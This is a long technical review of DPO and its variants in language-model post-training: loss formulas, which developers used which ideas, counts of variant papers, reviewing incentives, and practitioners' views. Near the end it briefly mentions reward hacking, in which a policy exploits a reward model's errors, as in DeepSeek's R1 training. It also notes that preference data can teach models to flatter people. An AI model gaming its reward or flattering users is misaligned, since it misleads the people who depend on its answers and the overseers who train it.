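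The second stage taught the model to do research with search tools. Chen and colleagues recorded long research sessions, picked individual decisions, and had several models redo each decision from the same point. One kind of pair corrected a common fault, in which the model answers from memory without searching and invents its sources. A typical answer cited seven made-up web addresses. A simple rule labelled these pairs by choosing the answer that called a search tool and rejecting the one that did not. For summaries and reports, another model checked the facts, and the team dropped pairs whose scores were too close. Microsoft had similarly isolated one decisive token in each pair for Phi-4.

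The stages took only 382 and 67 training steps. To find out whether they had narrowed the model in the way Meta feared, Chen and colleagues measured reward@k, the expected score of the best of $k$ answers. If three answers score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, reward@1 is their average, 0.5, and reward@2 is 0.73, the average of the better score in each of the three possible pairs. A model that always gave the same decent answer would have a good reward@1, but its reward@k would not rise with $k$.

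After DPO, the model scored higher than before for every $k$ tested, on tasks held out of DPO training. The score also kept rising with $k$, so the model still varied its answers. For this recipe, that is good evidence against Meta's concern, but it does not settle the question for long mathematical reasoning, because the held-out tasks were summaries, varied professional questions, citations and questions about the model's identity. The measurement was also taken before reinforcement learning, so it shows a better starting point but not how much of the lead remains at the end.

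### Small models and their losses

SmolLM3 and LFM2 are small models designed to run with little compute, and neither was trained with the standard DPO loss. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a variant that scores the chosen and rejected answers separately against the reference model. For SmolLM3's reasoning mode, the chosen answers came from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and the rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

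The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), from the American company Liquid AI, sets out one formula for several variants. With $\bar r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)/|y|$, the loss for a pair is

$$-\,\omega\, f\big(\bar r(x,y_w) - \bar r(x,y_l) - m\big) \;-\; \lambda\, h\big(\sigma(\bar r(x,y_w)) - \sigma(\bar r(x,y_l))\big)$$

The first term compares the two answers and allows a margin $m$, as SimPO does. Setting $\omega = 1$, $f = \log\sigma$ and $m = \lambda = 0$ gives length-normalised DPO. The second term anchors each answer separately. Setting $\omega = 0$, $\lambda = 1$ and $h(x) = x$ gives a length-normalised form of APO-zero, the version of APO that Gorbatovski and colleagues found best on Reddit summaries. According to Lambert, Liquid AI ultimately chose length-normalised DPO on semi-online data, followed by RLVR.

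Without the division by length, APO-zero equals KTO with its reference point $z_0$ at zero and equal weights on both answers, apart from a constant. SmolLM3 therefore used KTO's way of scoring answers under the name APO-zero. The parameter $\beta$ controls how firmly the loss keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling. For the worked pair with $\beta = 1$, the loss is −0.68 when the chosen answer gains probability and −0.01 when both answers lose it, almost the same as at the start. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two losses are −0.10 and −0.09, so the anchor hardly matters.

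Several groups claim to have introduced length-normalised DPO. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* introduced it under that name in July 2024, before Tülu 3. In the paper's tests on helpfulness and safety data, the method's answers were 15.9% shorter than DPO's, with no apparent loss of quality, and SimPO's were 22.9% shorter. Length-normalised DPO was also less sensitive to its settings than DPO, which may matter more than a slightly higher score to a developer with little money for tuning.

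The Allen Institute for AI kept standard DPO for Olmo 3 and changed the data. According to Lambert, who worked on the model, the team ran DPO on reasoning traces after SFT and built the pairs by delta learning, which relies on the difference in quality between the two answers. Because the institute publishes its data and code, outsiders can repeat the recipe. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) did so at a university in China for *WildTrace*, which studies whether one can detect which texts a model was trained on. They trained the 7-billion-parameter base model on 2.15 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement learning prompts, using 32 GPUs. They call this sequence realistic post-training. It matches how Olmo 3 was trained, but few of the largest models are trained this way.

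Nvidia's small models moved from DPO towards reinforcement learning. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a branch of training in which the 12-billion-parameter model used tools in a simulated workplace, where a program could check the results. Nvidia repeated DPO on the model's new attempts to keep the data on-policy. Four months later, Nvidia scaled up reinforcement learning instead. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists SFT, RLVR in many environments at once, RLHF and a second round of RLVR. Nvidia combined the environments because training on a single one had often damaged the model's other skills beyond repair.

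Nvidia returned to DPO in the version of Nemotron 3 that also handles images, video and sound. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), Nvidia began preference training with Mixed Preference Optimization, which combines DPO with BCO, a loss that trains the model on single answers labelled good or bad. Nvidia had the model answer questions about images and labelled the answers by whether they were correct. Lambert dates this mixed loss to the Nemotron 3 models of December 2025 and says a reward model scored the data, so Nvidia may have used the loss more than once, with different labels.

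### From academic idea to model report

The table traces the main ideas to developers' own models, including those of 2024.

| Academic idea | Documented use | Form in which developers used it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT term in the DPO loss | Llama 3, Nemotron-4 340B, Thomson | Added to DPO |
| Length normalisation | Tülu 3, LFM2, Thomson | Added to DPO, with the reference model kept |
| Conservative DPO | Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium | As published, on stored feedback |
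| Strength of preference | Nemotron-4 340B, Ministral 3, Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium | Reward model's scores or probabilities in the loss |
| Online DPO | Qwen2, Ministral 3, Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium | DPO on fresh pairs |
| BCO | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Added to DPO |
| APO | SmolLM3 | Replaces DPO |
| Delta learning | Olmo 3 | Choice of pairs, with standard DPO |
| IPO | Apple's models of 2024 | Only for models that supplied answers to the final training |
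| SimPO | EXAONE 3.5 | Alongside DPO |
| ORPO | Zephyr 141B | Complete loss, in a research release |
| KTO | **None in a large model** | Alibaba researchers tested it on Qwen1.5 7B |

The South Korean company LG released EXAONE 3.5, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, in December 2024. LG reports using both DPO and SimPO after SFT, and training in successive stages to limit over-optimisation. It does not specify which stage used which loss, so readers cannot tell how much SimPO contributed. The largest use of ORPO was in the open research community. In April 2024, Hugging Face, the data company Argilla and KAIST, the university where ORPO was developed, used it to train a version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B on only about 7,000 preference pairs.

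KTO is therefore the only one of the four best-known variants without a documented use in a large model. This is weak evidence about companies that publish little, but the developers in the table describe their recipes in some detail and do not mention KTO. The ideas at the top of the table, which were used in models of 340 billion parameters or more, all keep DPO's reference model and its comparison of two answers, so an engineer who already runs DPO can add them without rebuilding the data or the training code.

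### Fine-tuning services and the TRL library

Some companies use DPO on models they did not build. OpenAI added preference fine-tuning, based on DPO, to its commercial service in December 2024, starting with GPT-4o, and extended it to the GPT-4.1 models in 2025. Customers upload prompts, each with a preferred and a less preferred answer, and can set $\beta$. This shows that OpenAI considered DPO dependable enough for customers with small data sets, but not how OpenAI trains its own models.

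The data sets in such projects can be very small. *NEMO-4-PAYPAL* (2025) describes how PayPal used Nvidia's software to adapt one of Nvidia's open Nemotron models for a shopping assistant. The DPO stage had 5,594 training pairs, less than a tenth as many as UltraFeedback.

Developers who run their own training can choose among far more losses. TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, lets users switch its DPO trainer to IPO, the ranking loss of SLiC-HF, APO and several others by changing one setting. Its 2025 versions also had trainers for KTO, ORPO, CPO, BCO and online DPO, and offered SimPO as an option in the CPO trainer. Users could also combine losses with chosen weights, which is how the library supports Mixed Preference Optimization. Adding a variant to a library like this often takes only a few lines of code, so its inclusion is a sign that researchers and hobbyists are interested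 in it but a poor measure of how many finished models were trained with it.

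## How many variant papers appeared, and why

By March 2025, less than two years after the DPO paper, researchers had published roughly 170 works that modified, extended or analysed the method. New losses were still appearing in November 2026. Low training costs, the ease of changing the loss, conference reviewers' tastes and academics' limited knowledge of what the labs were doing all probably contributed, though the evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. Nobody appears to have asked the researchers why they wrote these papers.

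### Counting the papers

The figure of 170 comes from the reference numbers in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the literature by what each work changes: the preference data, the way of learning (offline or online, for example), the constraint that keeps the policy near its reference model, or properties of the trained model such as a bias towards long answers. A diagram cites representative works for each branch, and the survey numbers its references in order of first appearance. New references reach number 41 before the diagram and resume at 210 after it, so the diagram introduces 168 works.

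The count of 168 overstates the number of new losses because it includes the DPO paper itself and RRHF, which Liu, Fang and colleagues describe as concurrent with DPO. It also leaves out some research on DPO, because the diagram is selective.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote an earlier survey with the same main title and have since extended it to cover work up to September 2025. The same method gives 89 works in their diagram, in addition to the variants cited in their introduction. These 89 include data sets and applications, and Xiao and colleagues gave priority to peer-reviewed papers and influential preprints. Their total is smaller even though their survey closed half a year later, which shows how much the number depends on who selects the papers.

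Conference programmes cover much less of this work. A search for "DPO" in the 2024 programme of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, returns 13 results, or about nine different papers without the repeats. Three were posters at the main conference: Cal-DPO, β-DPO and Ivison and colleagues' comparison of DPO with PPO. The search misses SimPO, which NeurIPS also accepted that year.

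| Basis of the count | Period | Works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Fang and colleagues' diagram | To March 2025 | 168 | Mixes new losses with other work on DPO |
| Xiao and colleagues' diagram | To September 2025 | 89, plus those cited earlier in the survey | Favours influential papers; includes data sets and applications |
| NeurIPS search for "DPO" | 2024 | About 9 | Misses variants with other names |

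Liu, Fang and colleagues' survey came out 22 months after DPO, so 168 works amount to between seven and eight a month. Most of them must date from 2024, since IPO, one of the first variants, came out only in October 2023. At the same pace, the total would have passed 300 by November 2026. The pace may well have changed when many researchers turned to GRPO, but new papers certainly kept appearing.

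### Four papers from October and November 2026

DPO's weight for each pair includes the factor $\sigma(-\beta g)$, which is 0.40 for the worked pair and falls to 0.02 when $\beta g$ reaches 4. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats this decline as a loss of sensitivity and holds the factor near a target value during training. It reports better results than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Anthropic's preference data, and less dependence on the loss coefficient's initial value.

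Rafailov and colleagues had presented the same decline as a strength, because a baseline without it ended up repeating a single word. Both views can be right if a moderate weight works best. In that case the problem is largely how to choose $\beta$, and in 2024 β-DPO had already made $\beta$ vary during training.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), also from October, builds on a general formula for another family of losses. It treats good and bad answers as samples from two probability distributions and trains the model to estimate the distance between them. Each of the many ways to measure that distance gives a different loss. One gives KTO, another gives BCO, and a third, the KL divergence, gives a method called KLDO.

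In November, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, took up wrong labels. They give the example of two answers about Australia, one naming Canberra as the capital and the other "Sydney, as it is the largest city". If someone swaps the labels by mistake, DPO pushes every word of the Canberra answer down and every word of the other one up, including words that have nothing to do with the error. Their method weights the tokens one by one:

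1. It collects the log-probabilities of all tokens in a batch and gives each token a percentile rank.
2. At each position, it subtracts the chosen token's rank from the rejected token's. If the rejected token is at the 90th percentile and the chosen one at the 30th, the gap is 0.6.
3. It takes a large gap as a sign that the label may be wrong at that position, and gives the position less weight in the loss.

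This requires no reward model and no extra gradient computation. But a large gap may also mean that the model has the preference wrong and needs to learn from the pair, and the rank alone does not show which is the case.

The fourth paper, *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026), adds a diagnosis before training and a correction during training for a problem in DPO that it calls constraint drift. These four papers from a two-month period are only the ones that came to light, so four is a lower bound and the total is unknown.

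### Names that researchers used twice

Zhu and colleagues' PORT is the second method of that name. Lahlou and colleagues had already used it in 2024 for their mathematics data with altered digits. Several other names also have more than one meaning:

| Name | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PORT | Preference optimization on reasoning traces (2024) | Preference optimization via robust token-level reweighting (2026) |
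| RePO | ReLU-based Preference Optimization (2025) | Regret-based Preference Optimization (2026) |
| GPO | Generalized Preference Optimization, Tang and colleagues' formula (2024) | Guided Pivotal Optimization (2025) |
| GRPO | DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm | A preference method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group of annotators |
| RPO | Relative Preference Optimization | Nvidia's reward-aware loss, and also Regularized Preference Optimization |
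| ODPO | DPO with an offset | Online DPO, in Mistral's usage |

Liu, Fang and colleagues use GRPO in both senses within one survey. The two GPOs are different kinds of methods. The one in Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *GPO*, is a way of collecting training data that works with PPO as well as DPO. It splits a model's solution into steps and samples continuations to estimate how much each step changes the chance of a correct answer. The model then continues again from the most important step and is trained on the new attempts. Microsoft had used a related idea for Phi-4, at the level of single tokens.

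Reused names are weaker evidence of a large number of variants than they seem, because few short names are available. Only 676 names consist of two letters followed by "PO". If researchers picked among them at random, 31 methods would be enough for an even chance that two shared a name. Researchers also favor certain letters, such as R, G and D, which makes shared names even more likely.

Keeping track of ideas is a more serious problem than keeping track of names. For example, Zhu and colleagues credit the general formula $f(\beta g)$, which covers DPO and IPO, to Rafailov and colleagues, but it comes from a different paper, which Tang and colleagues published the following year.

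### Computing power favours offline training

Preference training with stored answers suits a university's budget. Suppose a group trains every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model and stores each number in two bytes. The weights take 16 gigabytes, and the gradient and two running averages for every parameter bring the policy to 64. If the reference log-probabilities are already stored, DPO needs only working memory beyond that. PPO with equally large reward and value models needs another 64 gigabytes for the value model, which is also trained, and 16 each for the frozen reference and reward models, for a total of 160. A common data-centre GPU has 80 gigabytes, so DPO may just fit on one if the batches are small, while PPO needs at least two and usually more. GRPO with verifiable rewards has since removed most of this difference in memory.

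Researchers can reduce the cost further by keeping the model's original weights fixed and training only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. Lahlou and colleagues trained their 11-billion-parameter model this way.

Ivison and colleagues and the Tülu 3 team also measured much shorter running times for DPO, though all of these measurements come from one institute. Xiao and colleagues rate the training cost of RLHF as high and that of DPO as low, without giving numbers, and recommend DPO where resources are limited.

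At least one academic group had access to far more than a single GPU. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, one of the November papers, used a GPU cluster bought with a US National Science Foundation grant and two national supercomputing systems, for which researchers apply for time. One case can't show what a typical group has, so the claim that most academics could not have run PPO remains an inference from the computing power it needs.

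Limited computing power explains why academics worked on offline methods. It does not by itself explain why they proposed so many similar ones, since the same machines could have run careful comparisons of existing losses. Such comparisons take many training runs, however. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least 24 settings for each of eight methods, or at least 192 runs for each combination of model and data. Someone who proposes a new loss can do a fraction of that work by tuning only the new loss and running the older ones at their published settings. Limited computing power may therefore favour new methods over fair tests of old ones, though nobody has measured how often it does.

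### A new loss can take one line of code

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, show how little a new method may change. They start from SimPO and compute the same quantity, the difference $M$ between the average log-probability per token of the chosen and the rejected answer. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RePO}} = \max(0,\ \gamma - M)$$

In the worked pair, $M$ is $-1.95 + 1.64 = -0.31$, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ the loss is 0.81, down from 0.98 at the start. RePO gives every pair the same weight until $M$ reaches $\gamma$, and zero weight after that. SimPO's weight falls gradually, and in Wu and colleagues' notation it is $\sigma(\beta(\gamma - M))$. With their settings for Llama 3, $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, the weight is 0.998 for the worked pair, 0.73 at $M = 0.2$ and 0.12 at $M = 0.5$, so the curve is already close to a step. They prove that SimPO's training signal becomes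 RePO's as $\beta$ grows without limit.

RePO's loss was also close to the 2023 RRHF loss. With $\gamma = 0$, it is exactly the ranking part of RRHF for a single pair. RePO adds the margin $\gamma$ and leaves out RRHF's SFT term. A second version, RePO++, keeps SimPO's gradual weighting below the cut-off. Wu and colleagues say that adding one line of code to SimPO turns it into RePO++.

RePO's developers also didn't have to collect any data. They used the training sets that Meng and colleagues had published for SimPO, with the same starting models and the same two automatic benchmarks. Llama 3 8B trained with RePO won 51.1% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons and Gemma 2 9B won 66.6%, which they call comparable to SimPO with a large $\beta$. Meng and colleagues had reported 72.4% for Gemma with SimPO. The two groups' results for nearly the same method thus differ by almost six points, more than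 the gain over DPO reported for most variants.

Many of the variants combine a few interchangeable parts. One needs a function (log-sigmoid, squared distance or a hinge, which is zero beyond a threshold), a score for an answer, a margin, and perhaps an SFT term. The score can be a log-ratio to the reference model or a plain log-probability, and either can be a total or an average per token. If the margin can be absent, fixed or different for each pair, there are $3\times4\times3\times2 = 72$ combinations. Researchers and developers have used at least these:

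| Function | Score | Margin | SFT term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | Total log-ratio | None | No | DPO |
| Log-sigmoid | Total log-ratio | None | Yes | Llama 3 |
| Log-sigmoid | Total log-ratio | Per pair | No | ODPO (offset), R-DPO |
| Log-sigmoid | Log-ratio per token | None | No | Length-normalised DPO |
| Log-sigmoid | Log-ratio per token | None | Yes | Thomson |
| Log-sigmoid | Total log-probability | None | Yes | CPO |
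| Log-sigmoid | Log-probability per token | Fixed | No | SimPO |
| Log-sigmoid | Log-probability per token | Per pair | No | RMiPO |
| Squared | Total log-ratio | Fixed | No | IPO |
| Hinge | Total log-probability | Fixed | Yes | SLiC-HF |
| Hinge | Log-probability per token | None | Yes | RRHF |
| Hinge | Log-probability per token | Fixed | No | RePO (2025) |

Some of the other 60 make little sense. A squared loss without a target, for example, would hold the gap at zero. But even a few dozen sensible variants are enough for many papers, and weighting individual tokens or varying $\beta$ multiplies the number further.

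Some groups published one variant after another. Six of the eight people who wrote the 2025 RePO paper had also written β-DPO, which varies $\beta$ during training. RePO removes $\beta$ altogether because, according to the paper, two settings ($\beta$ and $\gamma$) are harder to tune than one, but the paper's own tests show that RePO's score depends strongly on $\gamma$.

Surveys also suggest topics for new papers. Xiao and colleagues organise the field around open problems, such as the choice of reference model and the loss of other abilities during preference training, and write that "future research should prioritize the development of more advanced DPO variants". Of the explanations, the ease of writing a variant has the best direct support, because anyone can check how little one loss differs from the next. But it doesn't explain why people thought another variant was worth writing.

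### Reviewers reward new methods

Lipton and Steinhardt criticized the same habits in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), five years before DPO. They wrote that peer review in machine learning rewards technical novelty, so many papers propose several changes without testing which one matters, and credit a new design for gains that came from better tuning. They also thought that papers often used mathematics to impress. When Lipton was a young doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that his paper needed more equations, and meant this as a plain description of how reviewing worked.

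They only speculated about the causes. The field had grown rapidly since about 2012, which left fewer experienced reviewers for each paper. They suspected that inexperienced reviewers were more likely to demand novelty and to be impressed by an unnecessary theorem, and that overworked reviewers might reward papers that follow a formula.

The reviewing workload has become large. ICLR, another leading conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and collected 76,139 reviews, or about four per paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which models how authors and reviewers influence each other, cites these figures from the conference's organisers.

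In their model, authors choose between work designed for acceptance and more exploratory work, and reviewers choose between careful checking and quick judgement from surface signs. An author's payoff is the value of an acceptance times its probability, minus the cost of the work. Suppose an acceptance is worth 10, designed work costs 2 and exploratory work costs 3. These numbers are invented for illustration, as are the following acceptance rates:

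| Type of review | Designed work accepted | Exploratory work accepted | Payoffs (designed, exploratory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 35% | 0 and 0.5 |
| Quick | 40% | 25% | 2 and −0.5 |

Researchers do better with exploratory work as long as fewer than one review in six is quick. If designed work takes fewer resources, 1.6 instead of 2, that threshold falls to one in thirty. More designed papers then mean more reviewing, which makes quick judgement more tempting. Under suitable conditions, the community can settle into either of two stable states, one with careful reviews and exploratory papers and the other with quick reviews and designed papers. No individual gains by being the only one to leave the second state.

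The model does not cover DPO. Liu, Wang and colleagues call it a warning mechanism and decline to use it to forecast any particular conference. The comparison with DPO variants is an inference, but a natural one, because a one-line change tested on a ready-made benchmark takes about as little effort as designed work can. Liu, Wang and colleagues also cite Smaldino and McElreath's 2016 argument that rewarding publications can spread weak research methods even when nobody means to cheat.

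The DPO literature has some of the features one would expect from such rewards. Qu, Zhu, Yu and Kim, each writing with colleagues, all describe their methods' gains as consistent in their abstracts. Wu and colleagues claim in their introduction that RePO consistently outperforms DPO and SimPO, but they write in a caption that it "either outperforms or achieves comparable performance". Kim and colleagues' paper on their regret-based RePO passed review at ICML, a third leading conference, in 2026, although they had tuned only their own method for the mathematics experiments and said so in the paper.

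But conferences also accept comparisons of existing methods. NeurIPS accepted Ivison and colleagues' comparison of DPO and PPO in 2024, as a poster and in a workshop. *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi and colleagues' comparison of several variants, appeared in a student workshop of the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2025. Without the rejected papers, nobody can say whether a careful comparison is less likely to be accepted than a paper proposing a new loss. The claim that conferences prefer novelty is well-informed opinion from insiders, and nobody has measured how strong the preference is in this field.

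### Earlier waves of small improvements

Lipton and Steinhardt describe a closely similar earlier case. Researchers had published a series of new network designs for modelling language and credited their better scores to the designs. When Melis and colleagues tuned all the models equally well, a standard LSTM, a 1997 design that had hardly changed, scored best. In 2009, Armstrong and colleagues found something similar in search engine research. Papers kept reporting improvements over the same weak baselines, so the long series of improvements did not add up to real progress.

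SimPO and ORPO kept small leads over DPO when re-tested in Gorbatovski and colleagues' Arena-Hard comparison, whereas the plain LSTM had beaten the newer designs. In both cases, the new methods' leads shrank because the original comparisons had tuned the methods unequally. This suggests that the number of variants needs no explanation specific to DPO or to the secrecy of AI companies.

### What academics could not see

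University groups can't see how leading labs train their models, so they may spend months testing a loss that a lab has already tried and dropped. This could explain some of the duplicated effort, but the labs' unpublished experiments leave no public evidence of it.

One reason to doubt that this is the main explanation is that many people who proposed variants worked at companies that train models. Wu and Huang wrote the first RePO paper as interns at Alibaba. Kim's co-author Cho worked on the second during an internship at LG AI Research, which had used DPO and SimPO for its EXAONE 3.5 models. One of Yu's co-authors was at Meta. Lahlou began the first PORT paper at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which develops the Falcon model that he trained. An intern doesn't necessarily see how a company trains its main models, but these authors had some contact with the companies'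 work. Qu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, list only university affiliations.

The timing doesn't fit either. By early 2025, the Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1 reports had made the move to online reinforcement learning public, and new offline losses kept coming for at least 22 months. The researchers proposing them knew about the move. Xiao and colleagues report that offline DPO does worse than online methods and consider RLHF essential for complex reasoning. Kim and colleagues open their paper with the success of verifiable rewards and argue that many real tasks, such as customer service or safety decisions, have no reliable verifier. That is a fair reason to keep studying preferences, although Kim and colleagues built the preference pairs for their mathematics experiments from answers that can be checked.

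Researchers outside the leading labs are probably limited more by resources than by knowledge. Almost none of them can test whether a new loss helps a 405-billion-parameter model trained on fresh human labels, but they can test one on an 8-billion-parameter model with UltraFeedback, so they tend to study losses at that scale.

### The case for the wave

Many groups trying small changes at once can be an efficient way to search. Lipton and Steinhardt report that readers of their drafts raised this objection, comparing research to stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. That method takes many quick, noisy steps and usually reaches a good solution faster than one that computes each step exactly. They also concede that the 2012 paper that started the deep learning boom for images introduced several techniques at once without testing them separately, and that some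 later turned out to be unnecessary. Waiting for complete tests would have delayed an important result.

The comparison with noisy steps is imperfect. Noisy steps work because their errors point in all directions and cancel out over time, but the errors in variant papers mostly favor the authors' own method, because they tune it best. Averaging over a hundred such papers doesn't remove this bias, so the search depends on neutral comparisons, which cost the most to produce.

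Still, developers' reports from 2024 to 2026 document the use of about eleven ideas from this literature, including length normalisation and the SFT term. The literature contained some 170 works by early 2025, so that is roughly one idea for every fifteen works. The ratio is crude, since it compares ideas with papers and one of the ideas is probably more recent than the survey. There is no comparable figure from another field to show whether it is high or low. Failed experiments cost little, because a typical one used public data and a model of about 8 billion parameters.

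Because the variants were easy to run, people could publish small changes quickly, and others could more easily check how small they were. Wu and colleagues could rerun SimPO because its developers had released their data, and Zhu and Yu and their colleagues have released code for their own methods. Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison of eight losses would have been much harder if every method had needed its own reinforcement learning system.

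Liu, Fang and colleagues see DPO as a way to open alignment research to more people, and working on the variants probably trained students. A student who derives a loss, runs it on an open model and compares it with five others learns most of the skills of post-training on a modest budget. Nobody seems to have tracked what these students did next, so this benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

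## What practitioners say and what closed labs do not disclose

People who train models have discussed DPO in lectures, newsletters and podcasts since 2023. Most describe it as a cheap way to get a good model, and few say much about the variants. Much of this testimony comes from Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI. Several of the statements below come through him, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

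### DPO's inventors, 2023 to 2026

The IPO paper started a public argument in November 2023, and Interconnects published a timeline of it. On 21 November Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor with long experience of RLHF, called DPO "not well suited to initial RLHF training on real data" because it lacks exploration and a reward. Three days later Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, answered the IPO criticism with a one-page note on ways to regularise DPO. On 1 December Archit Sharma, a lead author of the DPO paper, posted a comparison showing that DPO, IPO and conservative DPO had similar win rates on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data.

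Sharma had a stake in that result because it meant nobody needed to replace his method. But Gorbatovski and colleagues, who had no such stake, later found that DPO and IPO scored almost the same on Arena-Hard.

In June 2024 Sharma and Rafael Rafailov, another lead author, spoke at an event run by the venture capital firm Scale Venture Partners. In *New ideas in AI*, the investors Basta, Abram and Kaufmann (2024) report their advice as "just try DPO first". They add that DPO sacrifices little or no performance in almost every case, and that Meta and Mistral already use it in production. Both companies' reports confirm the production use, but Xu and colleagues' programming experiments of the same year show that the performance claim was too generous even then.

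By 2026 Sharma was more guarded about DPO. In *The Post-Training Frontier* (Sharma, 2026), slides for a Stanford course, he still calls it simple and effective but notes that it does not use online data. He recommends verifiable rewards for mathematics, code and science, and warns that human preferences are unreliable and can teach a model to flatter people or overuse emojis. According to student notes on his Stanford guest lecture, *Post-Training, RLHF, and DPO*, DPO lacks a loop that samples the current policy, labels its new failures and trains again. This is close to Ammanabrolu's 2023 objection, and it carries some weight coming from an inventor of the method. The slides do not mention IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO, so Sharma evidently did not count them among the most important things to cover in a lecture with limited room.

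### Meta's reasons for Llama 3

Thomas Scialom, who led the work on Llama 2 at Meta and helped coordinate Llama 3, explained in July 2024 why Meta spent its money on having people compare answers. He was speaking on the Latent Space podcast, in the episode *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4*. For Llama 2 he had an annotation budget of millions of dollars and at first planned to buy about 100,000 written answers. After a few weeks, an evaluation showed that the model's answers were usually better than the annotators' own. Scialom said that a model trained to copy people also copies their mistakes, but that people can judge work they couldn't produce, just as he can tell which of two haiku he prefers despite being terrible at writing them.

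The hosts asked him, on Lambert's behalf, how much of the improvement in post-training came from RLHF and how much from SFT, and he answered "100% to RLHF". Interconnects then reported that he would spend 100% of his alignment data budget on preferences, although his answer was about what had produced the improvement and didn't mention a budget.

Meta's report on Llama 3 partly supports Scialom's remark, since it describes only a small amount of human-written SFT data. But every round also included SFT on answers that the reward model had selected, so "100%" can't be literally true. Scialom is arguing for collecting comparisons, whichever algorithm is used, and not for DPO in particular. He uses "RLHF" for any training on preferences, and Meta had used PPO for Llama 2.

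Interconnects quotes an unnamed member of the Llama 3 team as saying that the loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO "performed best empirically" and was easy to reproduce. Groups working on coding or mathematics could each prepare data at their own pace and feed it into the same loop.

Lambert presents this as confirmation that labs choose algorithms for simplicity. The quotation supports him on that, but the team member also says that DPO gave the best results. In the same article, Lambert writes that DPO scales more easily but that online reinforcement learning has a higher ceiling. DPO could have given Meta the best results despite a lower ceiling if Meta's PPO setup was weak, which its report does not rule out. The team member had a past decision to defend, and Lambert had his own group's recent finding that PPO was slightly ahead.

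The point about separate groups is probably the most useful part of the quotation, because model reports rarely discuss how a lab divides its work. A loss that needs a different kind of data, or new settings whenever the data changes, is harder to fit into such a loop than plain DPO. This difficulty would count against many variants even if they scored a point or two higher.

### "Not to the best model"

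In his 2026 lecture, Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks most labs have enough engineers to use methods with higher peak performance. He expects DPO to help most in recipes like Olmo's, where training data from many teacher models makes the model's abilities uneven, and less in cleaner recipes. He offers these views as hypotheses.

Lambert's models rely on DPO, so he has little reason to play it down. Two years earlier, in his Stanford lecture, he had predicted that there would be more DPO models than any other kind, because the method is simple and works with existing training software. The developers' reports of 2024 matched that prediction. Those of 2025 and 2026 fit his later view, since DPO now appears mostly in small, regional and specialist models. The reports can't show that the leading labs would have built worse models if they had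 kept DPO, because Meta and Apple haven't published their comparisons and the academic ones used much smaller models.

Lambert also claims that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of data changed scores far more than the choice between DPO and PPO, but Lambert co-wrote that study, so it is not independent support. Gorbatovski and colleagues provide some independent support, at least for the choice among offline losses. The claim fails for competitive programming, where Xu and colleagues found that PPO performed far better than iterative DPO.

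Lambert's view of the variants has changed little. In December 2023 he thought data and experiments mattered more than the small changes people were making to DPO, though he allowed that those changes might matter later. In 2024 he called slight tweaks to the loss marginal gains, and in the 2026 lecture he remarked that many papers went on making them anyway. But in the introduction to his chapter in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he also writes that DPO "catalyzed an entire academic movement".

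Gopalan opens his talk on DPO's flaws by calling the method very widely used, while Lambert asks why it comes up so seldom at the frontier. Both can be right, because the people who fine-tune existing models far outnumber the labs that build the largest ones. Gopalan's result also matters more if many people use DPO.

Cameron Wolfe, who wrote a newsletter article explaining DPO, says in undated comments under it that DPO is used less than it was but is still good for cheap work on format and style. A reader replied that it is the simplest baseline and often the strongest for small teams, and bet that running DPO after reinforcement learning for reasoning is now the default. Llama 4 and the reasoning versions of Ministral 3 were trained in that order, but Olmo 3, LFM2 and Thomson had the preference stage first.

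Another reader points out a limit that online training shares with DPO. As the policy improves, the reward model may no longer distinguish good answers from better ones. If that happens, any further rise in the score comes only from reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. DeepSeek had the same problem when it trained R1.

Starling's developers said in 2023 that they expected the best procedure to start with offline training and finish with online reinforcement learning. Thomson Reuters and the Allen Institute later trained models in that order.

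### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published

In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert lists five papers that people find when they look for a standard RLHF recipe: OpenAI's *InstructGPT*, *WebGPT* and *Summarizing from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's *Sparrow*, and Anthropic's *Helpful and Harmless Assistant*. All date from 2022 or earlier. They gave rise to a rule of thumb of 10,000 good instructions and 100,000 preferences, and Lambert considers their details far from how labs now train models.

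OpenAI's InstructGPT paper gives the number of prompts at every stage, the model sizes and the strength of the KL penalty. The company's o1 announcement names neither the reinforcement learning algorithm nor the rewards. OpenAI also offers DPO to customers, but we can't tell from this whether it has used DPO or any variant to train its own models.

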